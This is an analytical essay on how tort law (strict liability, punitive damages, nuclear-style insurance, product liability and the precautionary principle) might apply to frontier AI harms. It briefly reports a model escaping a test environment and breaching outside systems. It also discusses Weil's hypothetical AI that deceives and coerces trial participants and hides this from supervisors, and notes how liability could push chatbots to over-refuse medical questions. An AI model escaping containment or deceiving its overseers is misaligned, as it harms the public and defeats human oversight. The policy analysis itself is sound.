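The strongest argument for strict liability when the probability of harm cannot be estimated is that a court does not have to guess which precautions the risk justified, because no precaution discharges the duty. The court orders payment once it finds that the activity is on the list of those subject to strict liability and that it caused the harm.

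Under strict liability, the probability still matters, but the company has to estimate it instead of the court. In the earlier example of a $50 million precaution against a $200 billion harm, a company that expects to pay for the whole loss will buy the precaution if it thinks the odds are higher than 1 in 4,000. If it guesses too low and skips the precaution, it pays for any harm that results, and no judge has to choose between the mean and the median of the experts' estimates. The company is also likely to make the better guess, because it usually knows more about its model than a court could learn in a trial. This argument assumes that the company could pay $200 billion.

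In *The Case for AI Liability*, Weil (2025) also considers this an advantage over regulation. Regulators have to settle how dangerous AI is before they can write sensible rules, and experts disagree too much for them to do so. Under strict liability, each company can decide whether to proceed based on its own view of the danger, and it bears the consequences. Strict liability also rewards companies for taking precautions that nobody else in the industry has thought of, which negligence law rarely requires.

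A judge still has to consider probability when deciding whether an activity belongs on the list of those subject to strict liability. Henson (2024), in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*, argues that strict liability suits AI because its creators admit they do not know what it can do. This is persuasive as a matter of fairness, since people who release something they don't understand have a weak claim to make strangers bear the losses. But both Restatements require a serious risk, and not knowing how large a risk is doesn't show that it is large. A judge who has heard estimates from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100 would have to rely heavily on how severe the harm could be.

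### Putting frontier AI on the list

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil says courts should accept that argument, comparing frontier developers to people who blast with dynamite or keep a pet tiger. Like them, developers would be strictly liable for the foreseeable harms of building powerful systems they do not understand. Weil accepts that this would significantly extend existing doctrine, which has never covered software development.

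Ramakrishnan sees two obstacles in the case law. First, courts have generally applied the doctrine to people who use dangerous things and have refused to apply it to those who sell them, such as gun dealers. Second, as more companies build highly capable models, developers will find it easier to argue that the activity is in common usage, which rules out strict liability under the *Restatement (Third)*. The danger to the public could then grow even as the legal case for calling that danger abnormal weakened.

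In July 2026 an OpenAI model escaped from a test environment, which gave the proposal a concrete example. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, counts at least four breaches of outside systems and notes that OpenAI took nearly a week to realise it was responsible for the first one reported. Developers themselves say that their models are getting better at breaking into computers and that no guardrail is perfect, and Porcaro, who teaches law at Duke, argues that this description fits the doctrine. He would let victims recover the whole loss from either the company hosting a model or the person using it, so that judges and juries would not have to decipher cutting-edge research to decide what counts as careful testing.

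Porcaro acknowledges that the doctrine traditionally covers injuries and property damage, not stolen data or lost money, and suggests that state legislatures could extend it. But he also describes the model as having run with few safeguards. By Posner's reasoning, if better containment would have stopped the model, negligence can deal with the breaches, as it could with the leaking tank car. Porcaro's argument would be stronger if the model had escaped from a test that competent people had contained as well as anyone knew how.

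A legislature could bypass these arguments. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, published a model bill in July for lawmakers to adopt, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026). It would make frontier developers strictly liable when an AI model causes at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion of property damage or significant disruption to critical infrastructure. It covers only general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train and are powerful enough to cause such harm. Companies that only deploy a model are exempt, and a developer could not shift its liability to them by contract or defend itself by arguing that the model acted on its own.

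The drafting classes frontier development as ultrahazardous only when a catastrophe has happened, so nobody has to decide beforehand how likely one is to determine whether strict liability applies. Foreseeability still matters for models whose weights the developer has published, because the developer would be liable for five years but only for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes.

### Punitive damages after a near miss

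A company that causes a catastrophe may not survive to pay for it, which weakens any rule that applies only afterwards. Weil therefore wants courts to act earlier, when a model causes a small harm in a way that suggests a much larger one was possible. Courts would award the victims punitive damages, which are money on top of compensation, to reflect the larger risk.

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, gives the example of an AI system that runs a clinical trial. The system cannot recruit enough participants honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into joining and hides this from its supervisors. One hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected loss of $2 billion. Each participant would receive $100,000 in compensation and $20 million in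 punitive damages, an equal share of the $2 billion.

The general formula appears in Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*. One plaintiff's punitive award, S, is

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

N is the expected harm from catastrophes too large to compensate. CP is the plaintiff's own compensation, and CT is the total expected harm that courts could compensate. The last fraction adjusts for how relevant the plaintiff's injury is to the catastrophic risk. EP measures how far precautions against that injury would also reduce the catastrophic risk, and EA is the average of that measure across all compensable injuries. If precautions that halved the risk of the injury would cut the catastrophic risk by only 10%, EP is 10/50, or 0.2. A developer therefore gains little by preventing small accidents in ways that leave the catastrophic risk in place.

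Whether the formula works depends on what CT means. Weil defines it as expected harm but later says that a court could measure the harm the system has done. Leaving aside the adjustment for relevance, suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $10 million accident. If CT is the expected harm of $10,000, the victims together receive 1,000 times N, and a developer that faces this bill once in a thousand releases pays an average of N per release, as Weil intends. If CT is the $10 million of actual harm, the victims share only N, and the developer pays on average a thousandth of what it should.

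The clinical trial example follows the second reading, since it divides $2 billion among the victims without accounting for how likely the trial was to go wrong. That figure gives the right incentive only if an incident of this kind was certain. But in *Your AI Breaks It?* Weil writes that if there were 1,000 warning shots for every catastrophe, punitive damages could cover harms 1,000 times larger than anyone can insure. This is true only on the first reading, which serves Weil's purpose.

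On that reading, if a model has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion loss, the expected harm is $10 million. If the chance of a compensable incident was 1 in 1,000, the punitive award after such an incident is $10 million divided by 1/1,000, or $10 billion. The table shows how the award changes if the jury's estimate of the chance of the $10 trillion loss is a hundred times lower or higher.

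| Estimated chance of catastrophe | Expected harm | Punitive award after an incident |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000,000 | $100,000 | $100 million |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $10 million | $10 billion |
| 1 in 10,000 | $1 billion | $1 trillion |

A hundredfold error in the probability changes the award a hundredfold. The court again has to do the calculation that strict liability was supposed to make unnecessary, and it also has to estimate the chance of the smaller incident, which is uncertain as well.

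Weil replies that any policy on AI risk depends on some estimate of its size, and that a jury at least makes its estimate after seeing how the system failed. He says tests of the model could help by estimating, for each route to catastrophe, whether the model could have taken it and how likely it was to do so. In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, an episode of the podcast AXRP, he adds that juries can be wrong in individual cases as long as they are not biased in one direction, because companies respond to what they expect to pay on average.

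The last reply is weaker than it sounds. A company can't pay more than it has, so awards far too high do not make up for those far too low. Weil says in the same interview that liability policies currently top out at around $10 billion, the amount in the middle row of the table. There may also be very few cases to average over, and the same few experts may testify in all of them. Weil defines N as what a reasonable person with the developer's information would have estimated at the time, so lawyers would still argue about reasonableness.

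Existing American law would not allow these awards. Punitive damages generally require malice or recklessness, and Weil's *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk* acknowledges that no precedent bases them on harm that never occurred. The Supreme Court has said that few punitive awards above nine times the compensatory damages will satisfy the Constitution, and the ratio in the clinical trial example is 200 to 1. Weil thinks legislation is the more likely route.

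Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, doubts that the awards would work even if they were lawful. Small harms that reliably signal a larger danger may be hard to find, and a company facing erratic verdicts might get better value from lawyers than from safety research. Weil concedes that the scheme fails if such small harms are rare. If only ten occurred for each catastrophe, each award for a $10 trillion risk would have to be $1 trillion.

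### The nuclear bargain

Legislators faced a similar problem in the 1950s, when companies wanted to build nuclear power stations and there was no accident record from which to price the risk. The solution, now common around the world, makes the plant's operator liable without proof of fault. Only the operator is liable, so victims need not sue every supplier. The law also caps the operator's total liability and requires it to carry insurance or other cover for that amount.

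Europe's main treaty for nuclear liability is the Paris Convention. According to *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026), it provides cover of at least €700 million from private insurance, €500 million from the national government and €300 million from the member states together. In the United States, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 reaches much the same result by making operators give up most of their defences after a serious accident and by extending their cover to anyone else who might be liable. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) reports that insurers provide about the first $500 million and the nuclear industry collectively about the next $13 billion, with the government as a backstop.

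*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes that frontier AI developers alone be strictly liable for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause a catastrophe or easily could have, and that they be required to insure against them. Trout points out that liability is capped in practice even without a legal limit, because victims can collect no more than a company and its insurers have. A legal cap well above that amount, with compulsory insurance, would leave more money for victims than nominally unlimited liability. Without a cap, insurers would charge prohibitive premiums because the danger is so large and uncertain. Trout also suspects that raising the cap far beyond about $200 billion would make companies reduce their activity without making them more careful.

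Raising $200 billion would be hard, judging by the nuclear figures. After nearly seventy years, insurers carry only about $500 million of the American nuclear cover, so AI developers would have to provide most of the money. A proposal on the Oxford Law Blogs (2025) would require frontier firms to jointly cover any damages that one of them could not pay, with riskier firms paying larger shares. It would use computing power and revenue as proxies for risk, which nobody can measure directly.

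Trout proposes that the government cover losses that no insurer could bear and charge developers a fee for each training run. The American nuclear programme set its fees by multiplying a plant's power output by a fixed number, so the fees gave operators no reason to be careful once they had built the plant. Trout would base the AI fee on a regular survey of experts, most of them independent. The survey would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method that pays people more for an answer that turns out to be more common than respondents predicted. In theory, people earn most by answering honestly if they expect most others to do so. This is a practical way to agree on a number, but it rewards honest answers whether or not they are accurate, so if the experts are all guessing, the fee will be based on guesses.

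Weil rejects the nuclear model for AI. Engineers know how to make a reactor safe, so the law can rely on safety rules to prevent accidents and on the liability cap to organise compensation. No comparable rules exist for highly capable AI, so Weil wants developers or their private insurers to bear the extreme risks. But the companies cannot bear those risks in full, whatever the law requires. Trout's scheme would at least collect money for those risks in advance, without waiting for a smaller accident to serve as a warning.

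Nuclear liability rules may also be difficult to transfer to AI because a radiation leak comes from a known plant with one operator, while harm from an AI model may pass through several companies and a criminal before it reaches the victim. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* predicts disputes even over what counts as an AI incident.

### Benefits the developer does not capture

The main economic objection is that the developer would pay for all the harm and receive only part of the benefit, as in Ramakrishnan's example of the flaw-finding model. He is more worried about thousands of smaller decisions, such as how a chatbot should answer people who ask what dose of a common medicine is safe. Most have ordinary reasons for asking, but a few may use the answer to hurt themselves. If the developer has to pay for every such injury, it will train the model to refuse far more often than is good for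 its users. It might also stop selling to consumers, some of whom are mentally ill, and sell only to businesses.

Weil replies that the government should pay for public benefits directly, through grants, tax credits or prizes, instead of letting developers leave their victims uncompensated. The economist Steven Shavell also favours combining strict liability with subsidies. On this view, liability discourages a release only when its expected harm comes close to its benefits, and in most other cases it gives the developer a reason to find a safer way to provide the same thing.

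Ramakrishnan answers that a general subsidy would not change the decision about the medicine, because the developer would collect its grant whether or not the model answered, and would still save money by having it refuse. Only a subsidy for particular kinds of answer would help, and he doubts that any legislature could design one for a technology with so many uses. His argument is convincing for everyday information but weaker against a rule confined to catastrophes, because fear of liability for a biological attack gives a developer little reason to suppress ordinary medical advice.

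Limiting the rule to dangerous capabilities would be difficult. Skill at finding software flaws helps both defenders and attackers, and Ramakrishnan thinks any line between dangerous and useful skills would depend on the same weighing of risks and benefits that negligence already involves. The Future of Life Institute draws its line by the amount of harm instead, which is much easier to apply. However, its summary counts harm "per event or over any 12-month period". If that includes unrelated deaths, a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users could reach 100 deaths through separate incidents, and its developer would again have a reason to make it refuse questions about medicine. Requiring the deaths to share a common cause would largely solve this problem.

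## The case for answering only for discoverable dangers: product liability

Product liability is a compromise between negligence and strict liability. A maker can be liable without having been careless, but only if its product was defective, and in many places it is not liable if nobody could have discovered the danger at the time. This seems fair to makers, since it holds them liable only for dangers they could have found. Whether it also protects the public depends on who must prove what was discoverable and on how hard anyone had looked for dangers.

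### Defects of manufacture, design and warning

The modern American rule comes from *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963). William Greenman was using a home power tool, a present from his wife, when a piece of wood flew out of it and struck him on the forehead. The California Supreme Court held that a manufacturer is strictly liable when it sells an article with a defect that injures someone. It wanted manufacturers, not people powerless to protect themselves, to bear the cost of such injuries. Courts then had to decide what counts as a defect, and they settled on three kinds:

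- A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's own design, such as a crack in one bottle.
- A design defect makes every item dangerous, because the maker chose a bad design.
- A warning defect is the lack of an adequate warning or instructions.

A court can identify a manufacturing defect by comparing the item with its design, without estimating the probability of harm. But copies of a program are normally identical, so most claims about AI concern design or warnings.

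California has two tests for a defective design, and a claimant may use either. Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in an intended or foreseeable use. Under the risk-utility test, a design is defective if its benefits do not outweigh its risks. This test, unlike the first, needs a probability. California's standard jury instruction, which Ramakrishnan reproduces, lists the likelihood of harm beside its gravity and the feasibility, cost and disadvantages of a safer design. These are the elements of the Hand formula, applied to a product.

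The same instruction changes who loses when the likelihood of harm is unknown. Once the claimant proves that the design helped cause the harm, the jury must find for the claimant unless the maker proves that its benefits outweigh its risks. In the earlier example of a $50 million precaution, a judge applying negligence law who could not tell whether the odds exceeded 1 in 4,000 had to find for the developer, who would lose under California's instruction.

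Many other states are harder on claimants. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998) requires a claimant to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks. Weil's objection to negligence applies here too, because there may be no known safer design for a highly capable model.

The consumer-expectations test doesn't require an estimate of the probability of harm, but it only works when people know what to expect. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), the California Supreme Court reserved it for cases that jurors can decide from everyday experience. Jurors don't need an engineer to tell them that a chatbot should not encourage a child to kill himself. It is much less clear how safe an ordinary person expects a model to be when it can find flaws in banking software.

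### Hindsight and the state of the art

American courts have argued about unknowable dangers mainly in cases about missing warnings. The most demanding ruling is the New Jersey Supreme Court's *Beshada v. Johns-Manville Products Corp* (1982). Workers and their widows had sued asbestos companies over exposure that went back to the 1930s. The companies pleaded the state of the art, arguing that doctors had not recognised the danger of insulation products until the 1960s. The court assumed that this was true and struck out the defence anyway. It imputed knowledge of the danger to the companies, so what they actually knew didn't matter. It reasoned that the product was unsafe and that the companies and their customers should pay for the injuries instead of the victims.

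The companies had treated scientific knowledge as outside their control. The court replied that the state of the art is "partly determined by how much industry invests in safety research", so a company that must pay for harm from undiscovered hazards has a reason to look for them. The court was also worried about the trials that the defence would produce. Experts in the history of science would have to speculate about what researchers could have learned in a given year. If the industry had spent too little on research, the experts would also have to work out what it would have learned by spending enough.

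Two years later, in *Feldman v. Lederle Laboratories* (1984), the court limited *Beshada* to its own facts. A doctor had given his small daughter the antibiotic Declomycin several times between 1960 and 1963, and her teeth came in grey. Lederle had not warned about staining until December 1963. The court remarked that a warning of an unknowable danger "warns one of nothing", and held that a drug maker would be liable only for dangers that it knew or should have known about.

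But the court required the maker to prove that the information was not reasonably available, because the maker has the expertise, often tests its own product and sells it for profit. The maker must know what an expert in the field would know, pay attention to complaints from doctors and consumers, and warn of dangers discovered after the sale. Lederle had proposed a warning to the regulator in November 1962 but sold Declomycin without one for another year, partly because the regulator saw too little evidence against that particular drug. The court granted Feldman a new trial.

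In *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas Corp* (1991), an electrician at a naval shipyard blamed asbestos for his lung disease, and the California Supreme Court let the manufacturers present evidence that nobody could have known of the risk. Without that defence, the court said, manufacturers would become insurers of everyone who used their products. It also recalled its earlier warning that drug companies might stop developing new products if later science could increase their liability. California requires the claimant to prove that the danger was known or knowable, while New Jersey's *Feldman* put the burden of proof on the maker.

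*Anderson* still holds companies to a stricter standard than negligence does. If a manufacturer's own tests contradict other scientists' findings and it reasonably decides not to warn, it might win a negligence case. But it would lose under *Anderson* if the best generally recognised science of the day had identified the danger. An AI developer therefore could not rely on a reassuring internal evaluation once outside researchers had established the danger. A vague notice that the model may behave unpredictably might not help either, because the court did not want manufacturers to escape liability through warnings too broad to be useful.

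Justice Broussard agreed with the result but thought that it might not matter whether a danger was unknowable when a claimant relies only on consumer expectations. If courts follow that view, a family could lose a failure-to-warn claim over a chatbot because nobody knew of the danger, but win on the same facts by showing that the chatbot was less safe than its users expected.

### The European development-risk defence

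The European Community made producers strictly liable for defective products in 1985, with a development-risk defence that member states could choose to drop. A producer escaped liability if it proved that, when it put the product into circulation, scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Under Britain's version, the test was whether a producer of similar products "might be expected" to have discovered it. The European Commission thought this amounted to a negligence test and took Britain to court.

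The Commission lost *Commission v United Kingdom* (1997) because it had not shown that British judges would read their statute more leniently than European law allowed. But the European Court of Justice set a strict standard, holding that the defence depends on the most advanced accessible knowledge, regardless of the industry's usual practice or what the producer actually knew. Advocate General Tesauro, who advised the court, thought one isolated scientific opinion could defeat the defence, though he would have excused a producer for missing a study published in Chinese in a local Manchurian journal. A lone critic of an AI model might therefore count for more in Europe than in California, where *Anderson* refers to generally recognised science.

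In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), 114 people who had caught hepatitis C from transfusions sued in the English High Court. Doctors had known since the 1970s that some donated blood carried an unidentified form of hepatitis, but they had no test for it during part of the period when the claimants were infected. Mr Justice Burton held that patients were entitled to expect clean blood, and he rejected the development-risk defence because he read it as covering only unknown dangers. On his reading, a producer that knows some of its items carry a danger supplies them at its own risk, even if it cannot tell which ones. Germany's Federal Court of Justice had taken the same view in a 1995 case about a mineral-water bottle that burst because of a hairline crack.

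Later English judges have been more willing than Burton to consider, when deciding whether a product is defective, whether the maker could have avoided the danger. But his reading of the defence would still cause problems for frontier developers. They openly say that users can prompt models to bypass their safeguards and that models sometimes invent facts or pursue aims nobody intended, but they cannot find every such flaw before release. If a court described the danger that broadly, it would count as known, and the developer, like the blood authority, could not rely on the defence.

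The developer would describe the danger more narrowly, perhaps as one sequence of prompts that nobody had tried. The same argument about how specifically to describe a danger arose in *Hughes* and *Doughty*, but here the developer has the burden of proof. The developer could also point out that an infected bag of blood differed from the normal product, whereas a flaw in a model is present in every copy. A court might then treat the flaw as an undiscovered design mistake, which the defence does cover.

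### The new European rules

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces the 1985 rules for products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. The original wording was "after 9 December", but a correction in May made the start a day earlier.

The Directive makes clear that software, including AI systems, is a product whether or not it comes inside a device. It excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. According to the European Parliament's summary, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it also counts as a manufacturer. A firm that heavily retrains a published model could therefore become liable for the result.

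Under the old rules, a court judged a product as it was when the producer released it. Now a producer that keeps control of its product, for example by supplying updates, is also liable for defects that arise later, including those caused by an update or by the lack of a necessary safety update. Courts must also consider the effect of a product's ability to keep learning. A developer that runs a chatbot on its own servers keeps control for as long as it offers the service.

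A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey, adds that courts must be able to require the maker to present this evidence in an understandable form. That would matter for a developer whose safety record consists of thousands of test logs.

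The claimant must still prove the defect, the harm and the link between them, but the Directive softens this with presumptions that the maker can rebut:

- The court presumes a defect if the maker fails to disclose evidence, if the product breached a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
- It presumes causation if the product was defective and the harm is typical of that defect.
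- It presumes a defect, causation or both if technical or scientific complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that they are likely.

The presumption for complex products is the most useful one against an opaque model. The court asks how likely it is, given what happened, that the product was defective. It does not need to know how likely the accident was beforehand (the P in the Hand formula), which is usually harder to estimate.

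The development-risk defence remains available in a narrower form. The maker has to prove that the objective state of knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect, and the relevant period now includes the time when the maker controlled the product. If researchers publish a flaw a month after launch and the developer keeps the model running without repairing it, its ignorance at launch will not protect it. Member states may depart from the defence. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude it, Hungary limits it for medicines, and Germany keeps it except for genetically engineered products.

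Only individuals can claim, and only for certain losses: death, physical or medically recognised psychological injury, damage to property they do not use solely for work, and the loss or corruption of data they do not use for work at all. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), this means that a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand is liable without fault if the agent injures someone, but not if it loses the customer's money.

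A directive binds private companies only through national law, and many countries are late. Around August, Reed Smith found that three of the 27 member states (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania) had finished implementing the Directive, twelve had draft legislation, and five showed no public sign of progress. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), and Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, confirms that the German rules start on 9 December. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, reported on 4 December that Austria's government had still not put a bill before parliament. Claimants in late countries will have to rely on the old national law, which judges must interpret in line with the Directive as far as the national law's wording permits.

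### AI as a product in American law

No American statute addresses the question as directly. The main ruling on chatbots comes from Megan Garcia's lawsuit against Character.AI and Google, filed after her fourteen-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) reports that he had formed an intense emotional bond with a Character.AI chatbot, and that his mother blamed its humanlike design and lack of safeguards.

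In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss the case and treated the chatbot app as a product for claims about its design, such as its failure to confirm users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. That distinction will be difficult to maintain, because what a chatbot tells a user depends on how the company trained it. The case settled in January 2026, before an appeals court could review the ruling or a jury could apply it.

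Courts have disagreed about whether other software is a product. Ramakrishnan cites a Missouri appeals court's 2025 ruling that Lyft's ride-hailing app was a product, and a California trial court's 2023 ruling that social media platforms were not. The California court still let the negligence claims continue.

In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which has not become law. It would classify AI systems as products nationwide and let individuals, states and the federal government sue developers over defective designs and inadequate warnings.

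California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from pleading that the system caused the harm autonomously. The law preserves other defences, including evidence about causation and foreseeability, so a developer can still argue that nobody could have foreseen what the model did.

Even if courts agree that AI is a product, the design tests may not suit it. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Untangling AI Liability*, think design-defect law can handle opaque models because it depends on a system's results rather than on how the system reached its decision. They still reject a single liability rule for all AI. Ramakrishnan is more sceptical because training finds a model's weights by trial and error, so the real complaint may be that the company tested the model too little, or that its staff failed to notice a criminal using it. On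 this view, asking jurors about "an alternative design" would only confuse them. Abraham and Sharkey's argument is stronger when a chatbot harms its own user, because jurors can judge the conversation, but Ramakrishnan's is stronger for the catastrophes that worry developers most, which are more likely to depend on testing and monitoring.

### Whether the defence rewards ignorance

Manufacturers can reasonably object to *Beshada* that a company cannot warn of a danger nobody can discover, or set a price that covers the resulting injuries. The New Jersey court answered that spreading the cost among producers and buyers is still better than leaving it with the victims.

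The stronger answer is that knowledge depends partly on research, and this applies more strongly to frontier AI than to asbestos. University doctors could study shipyard workers without the manufacturers' permission, but outsiders usually have limited access to an unreleased model or its training records, so a danger the developer doesn't look for may stay undiscovered. Burton also suggested in the blood case that research a company keeps unpublished in its own laboratory is not accessible to others. On that view, a developer that hides an alarming result helps its rivals plead ignorance. The developer itself loses the defence by learning of the danger, which is one reason to suspect that liability discourages testing.

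*Feldman* and the Directive place the burden of proof on the maker, which removes much of the incentive to stay ignorant of dangers. A developer that ran few tests will struggle to prove that testing would have found nothing. But it could still avoid liability by showing that no existing method would have revealed the flaw, even if that was because the industry had spent so little on developing one.

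*Beshada* closes that gap by making diligent companies liable too. A court could instead deny the defence only to developers that had neglected safety research. The New Jersey judges thought such an inquiry hopeless, but they were imagining experts trying to reconstruct the 1930s. An AI case would involve budgets, test logs and internal messages from the past few years, so the inquiry should be more manageable. The court would still have to decide how much research was enough.

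American product liability, as Ramakrishnan points out, does not cover an unreleased model that its developer uses only internally or loses to a thief, so no version of the defence matters in those cases. Negligence law can cover them. In 2008, for example, the Florida Supreme Court held that an organisation holding anthrax owed a duty to guard against its theft and criminal use. Extending product liability to such cases could have odd results, because it normally covers everyone in the chain of distribution. A hobbyist who put a free model into an app might become liable along with the company that built it.

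The European Directive goes slightly further, because "putting into service" includes a company's own first use of a product in the Union for commercial purposes. Some internal use could therefore count, but a developer would normally have a defence if the model had been stolen before any release or commercial use. A business hacked by an escaped model could not claim under the Directive, since only individuals can.

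The Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an October debate in the European Parliament in which Socialists and Greens called for new legislation. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted it to cover the testing and development of AI, and so apply to models before their release. The centre-right replied that the EU's AI Act was enough.

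## The case for acting before proof: precaution in environmental law

Negligence, strict liability and product liability mostly take effect after someone has suffered harm, when a court decides who should pay. Environmental law more often imposes duties beforehand, because compensation cannot clean an aquifer or bring back a species. Sometimes it does so before scientists have proved that the danger exists. The best argument for such a precautionary duty is that some dangers can be proved conclusively only by the damage they cause, so a regulator who waits for proof will act too late to prevent it.

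### From German clean-air law to the Rio Declaration

The idea comes largely from Germany, where lawyers call it *Vorsorge* (foresight, or provision for the future). The Atomic Energy Act of 1959 used the word for the precautions a reactor's operator must take, and a clean-air law of 1974 applied it to industrial plants in general. Their operators had to limit emissions as far as the state of the art allowed, even if nobody could trace particular damage to a particular plant. In the early 1980s, many Germans feared that acid rain was killing their forests, and the government made large power stations clean their exhaust gases before scientists had agreed on the cause. The forests survived, but people still disagree about whether the filters saved them or the fear was exaggerated. When a precaution works, it is often hard to tell whether it was needed.

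German officials brought the idea to international talks on the North Sea, and in 1992 it entered the Rio Declaration, a statement of principles adopted at a United Nations conference. Under Principle 15, governments facing threats of serious or irreversible damage may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Janssen and van Asselt, in *Precautionary Principle in Court*, call this the best-known statement of the principle but point out that no definition is universally accepted. The versions differ mainly in how much they require.

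Principle 15 is a weak form of precaution because it removes one excuse for doing nothing but still lets a government decline to act for other reasons, such as cost. The 1992 climate convention is more demanding. Article 3.3, quoted in *The Precautionary Principle*, an article on energy and climate law, says that countries "should take precautionary measures" against the causes of climate change. The most demanding form prohibits an activity until someone shows that it is safe. The United Nations' World Charter for Nature (1982) came close to this. It said that activities should not proceed when their potential adverse effects are not fully understood.

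In the earlier example of a $50 million precaution against a $200 billion harm, the weak form would only stop the developer from using the experts' disagreement as a reason not to act. A duty to act would require some precaution, though not necessarily the $50 million one. Under the prohibitory form, the developer could not go ahead while the experts' estimates ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100.

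### What triggers the duty

A duty to act without proof must still require some minimum evidence, or a rumour could be enough to require a factory to close. European and Australian judges have set slightly different minimums.

Pfizer made virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers added to feed to help animals grow. In 1998 the European Union banned that use. Its governments feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and pass the resistance to bacteria that infect people, leaving doctors with fewer effective drugs. An EU scientific committee had advised that the additive posed no immediate risk to public health in Denmark, the country that had raised the alarm. Pfizer challenged the ban in court, arguing among other things that the EU had misapplied the precautionary principle. In *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002), the EU's Court of First Instance rejected all the company's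 claims, according to a case summary from the UN Environment Programme.

The court held that the authorities did not need conclusive evidence that the risk was real. But *Precautionary Principle*, a review of the court's case law, quotes a passage saying they could not rely on "a purely hypothetical approach to the risk". They first had to assess how probable and how serious the adverse effects were. In practice, the court accepted a reasoned scientific judgment without a figure for the probability. It also let the governments depart from their own committee's advice because they had given scientific reasons for doing so.

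*Telstra v Hornsby Shire Council* (2006) concerned a mobile-phone base station that Telstra, a telephone company, wanted to build in Cheltenham, a Sydney suburb where reception was poor. According to UNEP, some residents and the council feared that the station's electromagnetic energy would harm people's health. Chief Judge Brian Preston of the New South Wales Land and Environment Court held that the precautionary principle applies only if there is both a threat of serious or irreversible environmental damage and scientific uncertainty about that damage. If so, the decision-maker should assume that the threat is real unless the developer shows otherwise.

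Telstra won because the threat failed the first condition. Bateman and Cashmere (2006) explain in *Getting connected with the precautionary principle* that the threat must be supported by objective scientific evidence, and that public fear, even if sincere, is not such evidence. The station's emissions would have been far below the limit in the Australian safety standard, which already required phone companies to avoid unnecessary exposure where they could do so at reasonable expense.

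Both courts therefore require a threat with some scientific basis, and conjecture is not enough in either place, however terrible the danger. Preston also requires the damage to be serious or irreversible, while the European court leaves it largely to political institutions to decide how much risk the public should accept. A plausible but minor danger could therefore justify action in Europe but not in New South Wales. Frontier AI developers would rely on the need for a scientific basis if a regulator cited a route to catastrophe that existed only in theory, but this would not help them against dangers that their own tests had revealed.

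Later in 2006, in *Gray v Minister for Planning and Others*, the same Australian court applied Preston's conditions to a coal mine. The planning authorities had accepted an environmental assessment that left out the greenhouse gases from burning the mine's coal, and Justice Pain ruled that they should have required the missing analysis. But an appeal court later decided, in a different dispute, that a planning minister was not strictly obliged to consider such principles, which would make the precautionary principle closer to advice than to a duty. Two of the judges nevertheless found it "somewhat surprising" that the minister had not considered it, according to Mondaq's *Not strictly mandatory to consider ESD principles*.

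### Suggestive evidence in American courts

American judges faced similar questions earlier, when interpreting particular statutes. The Reserve Mining Company crushed iron ore at Silver Bay, Minnesota, and flushed about 67,000 tons of waste a day into Lake Superior. In 1973 the governments suing the company over water pollution began to argue that the waste contained fibres very similar to asbestos. Duluth and other towns took their drinking water from the lake. Doctors knew that breathing asbestos at work could cause cancer, but not whether swallowing it in water could.

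In *United States v. Reserve Mining Company*, one expert calculated that a Duluth resident swallowed about two-thirds as many fibres in 18 years as an asbestos worker did in four. A witness for the company, starting from different assumptions, thought it would take 60 years of drinking far more contaminated water to match a worker's exposure. The trial judge wrote that the exact hazard was "impossible to accurately quantify" because asbestos diseases take 15 to 20 years to appear, but he ordered the plant to stop its discharges at once.

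In *Reserve Mining Company v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1975), the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed that the company had to stop discharging waste into the water, but gave it a reasonable time to move disposal on shore or close the plant. The court could not find that harm was more likely than not, or predict that cancer rates would rise. But the fibres in the waste did give rise to "a reasonable medical concern". That was enough because the federal water-pollution law applied to discharges "endangering" health, which the court read to include potential harm. The company had to start reducing its air pollution immediately because there was stronger evidence of harm from breathing the fibres.

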